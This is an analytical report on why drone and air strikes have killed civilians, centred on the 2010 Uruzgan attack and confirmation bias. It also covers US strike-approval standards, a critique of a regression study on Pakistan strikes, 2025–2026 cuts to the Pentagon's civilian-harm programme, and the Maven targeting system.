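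An American special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed outside the village of Khod at 3 a.m. to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They found the village deserted and intercepted radio messages calling fighters together. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the force but could not establish that the people inside were hostile. The gunship left at 5:34, low on fuel, leaving a Predator crew in Nevada to keep watch alone. CNA puts the Predator's watch at about three and a half hours. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) puts the total American watch at more than four hours.

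*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the blog Geographical Imaginations, follows the messages minute by minute using McHale's file. The table compares some of the analysts' messages with what the pilot then told the controller.

| Time | Analysts to crew | Crew to ground |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two, near a car | A possible rifle and two "possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helps a child into the car | Possible use of human shields |
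| 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking | The analysts' view not passed on |
| About 7:30 | 21 men of fighting age, no women, two possible children | The same, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The crew based the "human shields" report on what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck. No one can know whether this was the moment the analysts had described as a man helping a child.

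The transcript shows that the analysts' report of children reached the ground forces, in a weaker form each time, although CNA says the ground forces did not know of it. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quick to see children but not rifles. The analysts also gave way, agreeing that the children could be teenagers and then cutting their own count to one. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

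The analysts also made mistakes. CNA found their descriptions less aggressive overall than the crew's, but they confirmed the crew's sightings of three rifles when nobody in the vehicles had a weapon. They counted no women, although women were on board. If the pilot had read out every message word for word, the commander would have had a less misleading picture, but still an inaccurate one.

The analysts' warning about direction was more valuable. Shortly before seven, two American jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. The analysts followed the route on a digital map and saw that the vehicles had passed every road they could have taken to attack the troops from the side. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed on the analysts' view and kept telling the controller about roads that seemed to lead south, towards Khod.

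The ground commander had meanwhile asked for helicopters to wait nearby as a precaution, but his request reached the crews as a call from troops already in a fight. They took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in on a team they knew well. At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, an officer three weeks into the job had the Predator's video on a giant screen but made no log entries for two hours and woke none of his superiors. The officer who relieved him at 7:35 saw that the vehicles were moving away and went to get a lawyer, who arrived shortly after eight. At 8:20 a colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, called Kandahar and pressed for an attack, though his deputy had just argued for waiting.

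Two helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles at 8:46 and then rockets at individuals. According to CNA, the vehicles were by then about 12 kilometres from the American troops, while Holder puts them 21 kilometres from the village. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. Within 25 minutes, observers had identified women and children. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted, and had travelled together in the dark for safety.

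CNA counts 23 civilian casualties. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Holder reports that American investigators identified 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan blamed the crew for inaccurate reporting and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was harmless. It also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that could have corrected him. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes McHale describing the crew's reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional". Four officers received reprimands and two junior officers milder admonishments. The US Air Force (2010) pointed out that its drones had fired no weapons, but the helicopters were acting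 on its crew's description. After the attack, Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene.

### How a belief survives contrary evidence

The Predator crew found a hostile meaning in nearly everything the travellers did. When the crew saw no weapons, the pilot suggested that the men were hiding them under their clothes. When the men got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left them in the vehicles. The crew took dawn prayers as a sign that the men were Taliban. They thought the convoy was going to attack when it drove towards Khod, and that it was probably flanking when it drove away. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything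 to avoid being hit, and he answered that it could have "travelled north".

This reasoning is unsound, because if one result makes a belief more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. Suppose the crew thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the men are fighters, and a 40 per cent chance of seeing a rifle when they get out. If seeing a rifle would raise the probability that they are fighters to 80 per cent, then seeing none must lower it to 30 per cent, since 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50. A crew that becomes more confident whether or not it sees a rifle is not testing its belief. The Air Force's inspector general identified the same problem, confirmation bias, in the Kabul strike of 2021.

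What experts are told about evidence can also change how they judge it. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The researchers said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had made a false match. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original verdict. The sample was small, but the prints had not changed, so the story was the most likely reason for the different answers.

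Pilots flying over the target make this kind of mistake too. CNA recounts how two American A-10 pilots spotted a column of vehicles near Basra, in southern Iraq, in March 2003. They saw something orange, wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles, and asked their controller, who said no friendly forces were nearby. They decided the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four.

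Holder explains Uruzgan differently. The rules of engagement allowed an attack if the people in the vehicles showed hostile intent, so the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movements. In his view, they concentrated on meeting these criteria for a strike they already wanted and never seriously asked whether the travellers might be civilians. He does not claim that they knowingly attacked civilians, and he acknowledges that one case cannot show how other crews behave. The transcript supports him considerably, since the crew admired the truck as a "beautiful target" long before anyone had approved an attack. If he is right, teaching crews about bias will help only a little unless someone is also assigned to argue that the people on the screen are civilians.

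The pilot told investigators that treating the movement as flanking was the most "conservative" call, because it kept the troops safe. His concern was reasonable, but it belonged in the commander's decision rather than in the pilot's description. A commander may well accept weaker evidence when his soldiers are in danger, but he needs a neutral description of what the crew sees. If the pilot treats doubtful signs as a threat when he describes the convoy, and the commander does the same when he decides, they allow for the risk to the troops twice without noticing.

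### Attention, workload and reliance on the picture

People can also look straight at something and miss it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small growths, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, far larger than the growths, into one set of scans. Twenty did not report seeing it, though eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. A crew searching video for a bomb may likewise miss a child they are not expecting. In Kabul, nobody noticed the child who appeared on the video two minutes before the launch.

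More video does not always help. Oron-Gilad and Parmet gave some participants in a simulated patrol a video feed from an unmanned ground vehicle. Those with the feed took longer to get their bearings and respond to threats, and reported a heavier workload and more frustration. The result applies more directly to a ground commander who has to follow a screen during a firefight than to a drone crew, whose main task is to watch video.

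In a simulation of decision-making under pressure, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods gave participants aerial video along with spoken and written reports. Participants trusted the video most and did little to check it against the other sources. Nearly all missed important changes outside the camera's view, although the other reports mentioned them. Neglecting a written warning in favor of live video is close to what the Predator crew did when the analysts told them the vehicles were leaving, although the participants were not choosing bombing targets.

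Israeli forces made a similar mistake in Gaza in January 2009. Soldiers had ordered about 100 members of the Samouni family to gather in one relative's house. The next morning several men went outside for firewood, and officers in a command room mistook the long objects in a grainy drone image for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed 21 members of the family. The battalion on the ground knew the family had been told to shelter there, and the officers who made the decision had access to this information.

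### The Gaza beach strike

On 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators watched several figures run into a compound at Gaza's harbour. Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas fighters would meet there, and had struck a container in the compound the day before because they believed Hamas stored ammunition in it. They fired a missile as the figures entered, killing one of them. A second missile hit others as they fled along the public beach. The strikes killed four boys from the Bakr family, three aged 10 and one aged 11, and injured four other children.

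The Israeli Attorney General acknowledged in 2019 that journalists' photographs from the ground made it easy to see that the figures were children. But he rejected an appeal against closing the case, because the officer who approved the attack had to rely on aerial video. The government also cited a military expert who studied the footage and found it very difficult to tell that the figures were children. The Israeli High Court dismissed the families' petition in 2022.

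A viewer could plausibly struggle to tell a boy from a man on screen. The camera's resolution is not public, but as a rough calculation, if each pixel covers 11 centimetres and the camera looks down at 45 degrees, a boy 1.4 metres tall is about 9 pixels high and a man of 1.75 metres about 11. To judge their height, the viewer also needs something of known size beside them. One naval intelligence officer felt sure that he had been watching adults, because a child and a man run differently. But boys playing on a beach often run, and fighters approaching a site hit the day before might have been more careful.

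The poor picture helps to explain why the operators did not recognise the boys, but it is less convincing as a justification for firing, because a camera that cannot distinguish a 10-year-old from a man provides almost no evidence that children are absent. Israeli forces said they had used the video to make sure no civilians were present. They also believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone except Hamas members out of the compound, but apparently did not use the camera to check. They could have looked for a way in from the beach even if they could not judge anyone's age.

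A sharper picture might have saved the boys in Gaza, but it would have made less difference in Uruzgan, where the camera was good enough for the analysts to identify children and the crew disputed the identification.

### Misidentification in Afghanistan

CNA attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, while Lewis and Vavrichek found that misidentification accounted for most incidents. Neither finding is specific to drones. Both can be correct if incidents of collateral harm tended to injure or kill more people than misidentifications did, as might happen when a bomb hits a crowded house.

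The New York Times found a much lower share in Iraq and Syria, under a fifth even at the sites its reporters visited. Record-keeping alone can't explain such a large difference. Most strikes there came from the air, and planners had chosen many of the targets, often buildings, in advance. American soldiers in Afghanistan often had to judge for themselves whether a stranger was about to attack, which left more room for mistakes about individuals.

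In one of CNA's Afghan examples, soldiers misidentified civilians without relying on a drone camera. On 15 May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, once from near the same spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. The attack killed one girl and wounded four. The soldiers were only a ridge away and in more danger than a Predator crew, but they too misread ordinary objects because they expected an enemy.

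### Remoteness and the willingness to kill

Critics also object to drones on moral and psychological grounds, arguing that people kill more readily when they are far from their victims and face no danger themselves. In *On Killing* (1995), Dave Grossman, a former American army officer who taught psychology, argued that resistance to killing weakens with distance.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s provide some support for the idea that distance makes it easier to harm people. An experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks to a man in another room. When volunteers could only hear him pound on the wall, 65 per cent continued to the highest level. The share fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. A drone crew's situation does not closely match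 any of these conditions, since the crew can see its victims but usually cannot hear them, and the victims cannot see the crew.

Rutchick and colleagues examined remote technology more directly in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017). Students believed they were operating a machine that killed ladybirds, though no insects died. Those who controlled the machine over a video link chose to kill more than those in the same room as it. This suggests that physical separation can matter even when people have a live picture. But the ladybirds posed no threat to the students or to any comrades, and the students had not spent weeks watching them. The students also did not have to identify legitimate targets, which is the step that went wrong in Uruzgan and Kabul.

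Many drone crews describe feeling close to the people they watch. In 2012, Colonel D. Scott Brenton, a Reaper pilot in New York State, told the New York Times that he regularly watched parents with their children and children playing football. Crews may follow the same man for weeks and then have to study the aftermath of the missile strike, when a fighter pilot would usually have left. But watching people for a long time does not guarantee sympathy. The Predator crew in Uruzgan watched families travel, pray and repair their cars. By the time the families crossed a river, the crew had decided they were hostile and hoped they would drown.

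Research on stress does not settle the matter either, because it measures how the work affects crews afterwards, and somebody who fires readily may still suffer for it later. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 American drone operators, and 4.3 per cent reported symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder. Otto and Webber (2013) compared medical records and found similar rates of mental health problems in drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, after allowing for differences such as age and past deployments. Some pilots probably hide their symptoms for fear of losing permission to fly.

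Remoteness plausibly makes killing easier for drone crews, but this is unproven, and it does not explain the known mistakes well. The Kunar soldiers and the A-10 pilots near Basra were close to their targets and made errors very similar to those of the crew in Nevada. Remoteness could still make a crew a little quicker to act on a mistaken belief. To measure this, researchers would have to show the same ambiguous video to crews in different places and compare how often they chose to fire, preferably without telling them the study's purpose.

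### The case for remote crews

Remote crews also have advantages. Nobody on the ground can shoot at them, so they don't have to fire in self-defense and can wait without the fear that might push a soldier or helicopter pilot into a quick decision. Several people can study the picture at once. A drone operator interviewed by Coffee or Die Magazine after the Kabul strike said multiple people had watched every engagement he had taken part in.

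All these conditions were present in Uruzgan for most of the morning. The crew was safe in Nevada, the ground commander was prepared to wait, and people at several bases were watching. But the crew came to share the fear of the troops it was protecting, and the people watching helped little because their doubts did not reach the person deciding.

Suppose four people each have an even chance of noticing a child on the screen. If they watch independently, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them will see the child. But if their reports all go through one crew member, who passes on only half of them, the commander's chance of hearing about the child falls to 47 per cent. Adding another four watchers would raise it to just under 50 per cent. In practice the watchers are not fully independent, since they see the same picture and have often been told the same things about the people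 in it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* notes that extra analysts may slow a strike when American lives are at risk. One reconnaissance battalion in a violent area had revised its procedures to get Predator strikes more quickly. The danger of delay is a fair reason to act on incomplete information when soldiers are under fire, but it was a much weaker reason in Uruzgan, where the convoy had been moving away from the troops for well over an hour.

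### Crews' and analysts' power to object

A pilot can refuse a plainly illegal order, but most doubtful strikes do not seem plainly illegal to the people carrying them out. Raman and colleagues suggested that operators seldom protest before a strike, though they relied on one pilot's memoir. In the better-documented cases, people quite often raised doubts but failed to stop the attack.

After the first missile at the Gaza beach, the drone operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, because they worried about hitting civilians outside it. They appear to have received no answer before the second missile. In the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the crew of the AC-130 gunship had even more reason for doubt. Their targeting system first pointed to an empty field, so they searched nearby and settled on a large compound, the hospital, that roughly matched the description. The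 navigator questioned the distance between the two places. The sensor operator went back to the original coordinates, found the real target building, and remarked that nobody at the first compound was doing anything hostile. The crew asked the ground for a fuller description and heard about an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital had a covered gate, so the crew decided it was the target.

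That crew did much of what a cautious crew should do, but their question didn't reveal the mistake because the answer described both buildings. They would have had a better chance of finding it if they had asked what distinguished the target from the other building.

No armed force appears to publish how often someone objects to a proposed strike, or how often an objection prevents one. Public cases make objections look less effective than they are, because a strike that an analyst stops harms nobody and so is rarely investigated. Written rules giving staff a right to object are easier to find than these figures. In 2018, an American task force operating in Somalia allowed everyone in its operations centre to speak up at any point, and required staff to report discrepancies however far the strike had advanced. A junior analyst may still hesitate to challenge a pilot or a colonel, particularly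 if nobody else does.

An ally can make it much easier to refuse. In another version of Milgram's experiment, only 4 of 40 people went on to the highest shock after two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue. The ground commander in Uruzgan never learned that trained analysts thought the vehicles were leaving, so he could not weigh their doubts against his own fears. The analysts had no radio link to his team and could not know what the crew was telling it.

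## Approval rules and checks before a strike

A commander who has heard every doubt about a target must still decide how much doubt to accept, and an approval rule partly limits that choice. In the guesthouse example, analysts without an independent informant were only 72 per cent sure of their target. An officer who needs only "reasonable" certainty might strike on that basis. Under a stricter rule, he would have to seek a better source, keep watching or drop the case.

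In a hypothetical example, a headquarters receives 100 proposed strikes. Fifty have a 2 per cent chance of harming a civilian, 30 have a 10 per cent chance and 20 have a 30 per cent chance. If the commander approves them all, about ten will harm civilians. If he accepts a risk of no more than 5 per cent, he carries out 50 strikes, and about one harms civilians. His staff then watch the other 50 targets for longer and, for half of them, find a moment when the risk is only 2 per cent. This brings the total to 75 strikes, of which one or two harm civilians, about 85 per cent fewer than if he had approved all 100.

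The calculation only works if the estimates reflect the evidence. The Predator crew in Uruzgan grew more confident regardless of what it saw, and a strike based on such confidence could satisfy even a very strict rule.

### Collateral damage estimates and legal review

Before a planned strike, specialists estimate how many civilians it would kill or injure if the weapon worked as intended. They mark the area around the aim point where blast and fragments could hurt people, then list the buildings inside it. If one of them is a house, they look for a way to spare it, such as a smaller warhead, a fuse that sets off the bomb underground or a different direction of attack. If they can't, they estimate how many people will be inside, based on its size, its use and the time of day. The hour of an attack can matter as much as the size of the bomb, because at midnight a school is empty and the flats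 next to it are full.

Commanders compare the estimated number of civilian deaths with a set limit. They can usually approve a strike below the limit themselves but have to refer one above it to a superior. The limit isn't the same as the legal test of proportionality, because two expected deaths could be excessive if the target is minor. But a number is easier to check than a judgement, and staff may come to treat any number of deaths below the limit as acceptable.

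A limit on expected civilian deaths treats risk differently from a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian will be harmed. A strike that is sure to kill two bystanders has the same expected toll as one with a 5 per cent chance of killing 40, so a limit of two would permit both. The near-certainty rule would forbid the first but might permit the second, because there is a 95 per cent chance that no civilian dies.

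The estimate of civilian deaths includes only people whom the planners consider civilians. In Kabul, the strike cell mistook Zemari Ahmadi for a bomber, so his death would not have counted towards any limit. The estimate also depends on the planners knowing who lives nearby. At Hawija, they expected no civilian deaths because they did not know about the displaced families around the bomb factory.

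The lawyer who reviews the strike depends on the same file as the commander. He can advise that ten expected deaths are too many for a minor target, but he usually has no way of knowing that analysts have linked a phone to the wrong man. Raman and colleagues use a model of the approval process in which the intelligence officer's assessment carries more weight than the analysts' reports, and the drone operators' observations carry the least. If the model is right, the lawyer and the commander both rely heavily on one intelligence officer to have questioned the sources.

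### From reasonable to near certainty

Under President Bush, strikes outside declared war zones required reasonable certainty that no civilians would be harmed. President Obama greatly increased the number of strikes in Pakistan and faced growing criticism of the civilian deaths. *Biden can reduce civilian casualties during US drone strikes. Here's how*, a Brookings article by Raman and colleagues, lists four conditions in the policy Obama announced in May 2013. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capturing him had to be infeasible. Officials also needed near certainty about his identity and near certainty that the strike would cause no civilian casualties.

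The identity condition guards against misidentification, and the casualty condition guards mainly against collateral harm. The policy did not define "near certainty" as a percentage. If it meant 95 per cent, and the two risks were independent, a strike that barely met both conditions would still have about a 10 per cent chance of misidentifying the target, causing civilian casualties, or both. The identity condition also made signature strikes harder to justify.

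### Raman, Lushenko and Kreps on Pakistan

Raman and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the stricter standard in their preprint of December 2021. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on American drone strikes in Pakistan for 2002 to 2019, and took the midpoint wherever the Bureau gave a range of deaths. (They describe the data as covering 351 strikes, but their results add up to 430.)

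Their method is a regression discontinuity in time. They plot civilian deaths by month, mark the date when the rule changed, and fit one straight line to the months before and another to the months after. If the lines meet at that date, deaths did not change suddenly. If the second line starts well below the end of the first, the gap is the estimated effect of the rule. Gradual improvements, such as better cameras, should change the slope of the lines rather than create a gap. But the method cannot separate the rule from anything else that changed abruptly at about the same time.

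The researchers dated the change to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's announcement. They had interviewed Luke Hartig, who helped write the standard as a White House counterterrorism official, and Jamil Jaffer, a former senior lawyer for congressional committees. They also used a statistical search to find the sharpest break in the trend in deaths, which gave a range of May to August 2011.

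With that cutoff, they estimated that the standard reduced civilian deaths by about 12 a month, or two per strike. The share of the dead who were militants rose by about 20 percentage points. The totals in the preprint can also be divided into three periods:

| Strikes in Pakistan | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike | Civilians as a share of the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
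| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 27% |
| July 2011 to the announcement in May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 12% |
| After the announcement | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 2% |

Brookings attributes the first 263 strikes to the Obama administration, but that total appears to include Bush's strikes. In October 2006, under Bush, 81 civilians died. That month is too early to affect the regression, which goes back at most four years, but it raises the average for the first period.

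The researchers then simulated what would have happened without the stricter standard. They assigned each strike after the change the civilian death toll of a random Obama strike from before it, and repeated this 5,000 times. On average, the simulated strikes killed 2.8 civilians each, and 320 more civilians in total than the real strikes did. This is a reasonable estimate of the lives saved if the rule caused the whole improvement. The simulation doesn't show that it did, because it assumes that nothing else would have made the later strikes safer.

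### Robustness checks

The estimated reduction of 12 deaths a month comes from comparing the 22 months on either side of the cutoff. Comparing four years on either side lowers the estimate to 8.5 a month, and the reduction per strike from two deaths to one. The preprint also gives more cautious results that allow for uncertainty in the bias correction. In these, if the rule had no effect, a monthly difference as large as the one estimated would still appear about 7 per cent of the time in the shorter window and 14 per cent in the longer one. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 per cent.

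Several checks support the result. When the researchers left out the period from July 2011 to May 2013, in case officials introduced the standard gradually, the estimated reduction grew to about 15 deaths a month. They also tried every month from October 2010 to May 2013 as the cutoff and found the strongest result around mid-2011. The weather, the number of militants killed and the number of strikes did not change suddenly at the cutoff.

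But they found no significant break at the cutoff when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly figures. They still argue that the rule worked by making each strike safer, because average deaths per strike were significantly lower after the cutoff than before it. However, an average can fall gradually for many reasons, and they were looking for a sudden break to separate the rule's effect from those other causes.

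### Other explanations for the fall

The choice of cutoff is the main weakness. A search for the sharpest break in a series will always find one, so a large gap at that point is less surprising than it looks. The interviews give July 2011 some independent support, but they took place a decade later, and one of the two officials was describing his own policy. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the true date is unknown. The regression also gives the most weight to the months nearest the cutoff, so a single deadly strike in early 2011 could have widened the gap considerably. That March, a drone attack on a tribal meeting in Datta Khel killed about 40 people, many of them civilians.

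Other changes around that time could also have reduced civilian deaths. In May 2011, two months before the cutoff, American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan without telling its government, and relations between the two countries worsened. The average number of strikes fell from about five to three a month, counting only months with strikes. That alone would have reduced civilian deaths from about 12 to 7 a month, even if each strike had remained as deadly. The researchers add that the most dangerous militants may already have been dead, and that the survivors may have changed their behaviour in ways that put fewer civilians at risk. War on the Rocks credits the American campaign in Pakistan, particularly in Obama's second term, with killing senior militants with little harm to civilians, and likens it to the al-Zawahiri strike, which depended on good intelligence and timing.

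Better weapons and sensors could also explain part of the fall. Raman and colleagues respond that a more capable drone still harms civilians if commanders operate under a loose standard. This is plausible, but a strict standard might have led to fewer strikes or more mistakes if crews had lacked the equipment to meet it.

The data come largely from news reports, so a change in how reporters or their sources described the dead would look like a change in the strikes. After July 2011, the average number of civilians killed per strike fell from 2.3 to 0.5, while the number of militants fell only from 6.3 to 5.5. Either more careful targeting or a growing habit of calling unidentified men militants would produce that pattern.

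A comparison with a country where the standard stayed the same would help separate the rule's effect from these other changes. Raman and colleagues considered Afghanistan but lacked suitable data. The near-certainty policy also covered strikes in Yemen, yet the civilian casualty rate that Lewis measured there rose. According to Brookings, some strikes in Yemen came under a looser standard because they defended American forces, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that the same written rule can have different results where intelligence is weaker.

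*Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing* estimates that civilians may have made up more than 20 per cent of those killed between 2002 and 2012, but only 3.5 to 4.4 per cent between 2013 and 2021. It also concludes that the United States struggled to meet the near-certainty standard because it had not made preventing civilian harm a routine part of its work.

Civilian deaths in Pakistan clearly fell, and stricter approval probably helped. The claim that one rule saved 320 lives is much less secure.

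The strikes the rule prevented may also have had some military value. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Raman and colleagues deny that there was any trade-off, because the change did not lead to terrorist attacks on the United States from Pakistan. This is weak evidence, since such attacks were also rare under the looser standard, and a militant who escaped might have killed people in Pakistan or Afghanistan instead. Writing for Brookings, the same researchers mention a policy analyst who thought the standard had caused "missed opportunities". They reply that it at least makes officials prove that an opportunity existed.

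### NATO's changes in Afghanistan from 2009

According to CNA, NATO's force in Afghanistan at first tried and failed to reduce civilian casualties by changing how it planned operations. In 2005, at the request of the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, the force adopted rules for approving operations. Its commander issued a directive on tactics in 2007, and the force redrafted it in 2008, but deadly incidents continued. American troops in Iraq had meanwhile revised their guidance to reduce shootings at checkpoints and around convoys, but nobody applied those lessons in Afghanistan.

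The Farah bombing of May 2009, which killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, led to larger changes. The new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, believed civilian deaths were undermining the whole mission. Planners began to look for risks to civilians before an operation and to prepare alternatives to heavy weapons. For example, a unit might place snipers around a village in advance so it would not need to call for artillery or a bomb if insurgents opened fire. Staff also gave more priority to establishing a pattern of life beforehand.

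When nobody is in immediate danger, a unit can also wait. It can surround a house instead of bombing it, or wait until a suspect is away from his family and then follow him. Waiting carries little risk if the suspect is likely to reappear, but great risk if he is about to attack. Preparation can make waiting possible, because soldiers who have cover and a clear view have less need to fire at once.

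CNA reports that casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in casualties among its own troops. In some settings, operations became more effective. Lewis, the paper's author, attributes this to moving important decisions to the planning stage, when people were under less pressure.

Brookings is less favourable about one part of McChrystal's approach, a proposed medal for "courageous restraint". It says the initiative saved more civilians but failed because more American soldiers became casualties. Neither account gives the figures needed to settle the matter. The number of American troops in Afghanistan more than doubled between early 2009 and late 2010, so their losses would probably have risen under any rules. A fair comparison would measure casualties on both sides for the same kinds of operation before and after the changes.

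Serious problems with drones remained despite the improvement. The Uruzgan attack took place in February 2010, after McChrystal's changes had begun. Lewis found that drone engagements were ten times as likely to harm civilians in the year starting that summer. According to CNA, the United States applied the lessons from Afghanistan to its campaign against Islamic State "from day one", but planners in that campaign approved the Tabqa targets on outdated intelligence.

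### American policy from 2017 to 2022

President Trump loosened the rules for strikes outside war zones in 2017. The text, which the government released in 2021, kept near certainty of no civilian harm as the general standard but allowed exceptions, so Brookings oversimplifies when it describes the change as a return to reasonable certainty. Crews and analysts are most likely to mistake adult men for fighters, yet the New York Times reported that plans for some countries required only reasonable certainty for adult men, while keeping near certainty for women and children.

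Trump also ended an Obama-era requirement to publish casualty figures for these strikes. War on the Rocks argued that the alarm over this was exaggerated because the official figures were already unreliable. Even so, outsiders can challenge a published figure if it seems too low.

When President Biden took office, he imposed temporary limits similar to the near-certainty standard and moved decisions on strikes back to the White House. The Kabul strike of August 2021 appears to have been an exception, according to Brookings. In 2022 his administration adopted new rules for strikes outside war zones, and the Pentagon began a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that covered all the armed forces.

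The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff, collect data and spread good practice. It also placed specialists in the regional commands, where they tried to find out who lived in an area and how a strike might affect them. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that some of these specialists acted as a "red team" assigned to challenge proposed strikes. Nobody seems to have had that role in the Uruzgan or Kabul attacks.

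### Staff, offices and strike authorities in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's inspector general began reviewing the plan at the end of 2024, before Trump returned to office, to assess how effectively the Pentagon had carried it out (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, 2026). Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general found progress until February 2025, when the acting head of Pentagon policy and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision, but the department began shutting down parts of the plan. Meetings stopped, staff left or moved to other jobs, and some funding ended, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center.

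According to Al Jazeera's Arabic-language account of the watchdog's report, the Pentagon had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of 2025 and had left 133 actions unfinished. Just Security notes that many of the findings match earlier research on how the Biden administration had carried out the plan, so the cuts do not explain all of the shortfall.

Reporters have obtained more detailed staff figures:

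| Staff working on civilian harm | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 |

Turse (2026), who had seen an unreleased Pentagon report, gives the figures for the center in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The other figures are from ProPublica. The whole programme had cost around $80 million a year, a tiny part of the defence budget.

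The military commanders did not ask for these cuts. In early 2025, Hegseth polled them on whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or close the programme. ProPublica found that nine chose the first option and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that cuts would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". Army Secretary Dan Driscoll later told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a request to repeal the law behind the center. The Intercept (2026) reports that Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of harm assessments, thought even the watchdog's report too mild and called it a "whitewash".

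*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security staff who said that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. If they are right, lower-ranking officers can approve more kinds of strike, with fewer people above them to question the evidence. The administration also fired the military's top lawyers, according to The Intercept (2026). Lawyers still advise commanders, but they may be more reluctant to object after seeing their superiors dismissed.

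The Pentagon's casualty report for 2025 acknowledged 153 civilian deaths, all from three air strikes in Yemen that April. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) notes that 80 died in an attack on the port of Ras Issa and 68 in an attack on a migrant detention centre in Saada. Another 18 incidents were still under investigation. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) points out that the total excludes everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Human Rights Watch puts those deaths at 221 or more and considers the strikes unlawful.

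In February 2026, on the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. ProPublica reports that, according to early accounts of the military's unpublished investigation, the cause was outdated intelligence. A specialist with the authority to challenge the target might have asked how old the information was, but nobody has shown that the cuts caused the mistake. The timing is even less clear for Yemen, where the deadly strikes came about two months after the first proposals to shrink the programme. Published accounts don't attribute the school attack or the Yemen strikes to drones, so these cases are evidence about American targeting in general.

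The cuts also make later mistakes harder to discover. The Pentagon stopped funding a database of civilian harm, and the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the one in Minab, according to Turse. The center has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* cites a defence official's claim that Maven, a military data system built by the software company Palantir, offers civilians a "better layer of protection". Without figures on civilian harm, the official's assurance is weak evidence that Maven protects civilians better.

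In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about the number that nine commanders had wanted to keep a year earlier. The regional commands would get their specialists back, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, which works with all the services. The plan was still a proposal when ProPublica reported it in August.

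## What autonomous target recognition can and cannot identify

Maven, which the defence official credited with protecting civilians, began in 2017 as an experiment in using software to search drone video. Analysts had been searching the footage frame by frame for objects that might be visible for only a moment (Al-Monitor, 2026). Maven now combines many kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. More than 100,000 people use its main platform, the Maven Smart System (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

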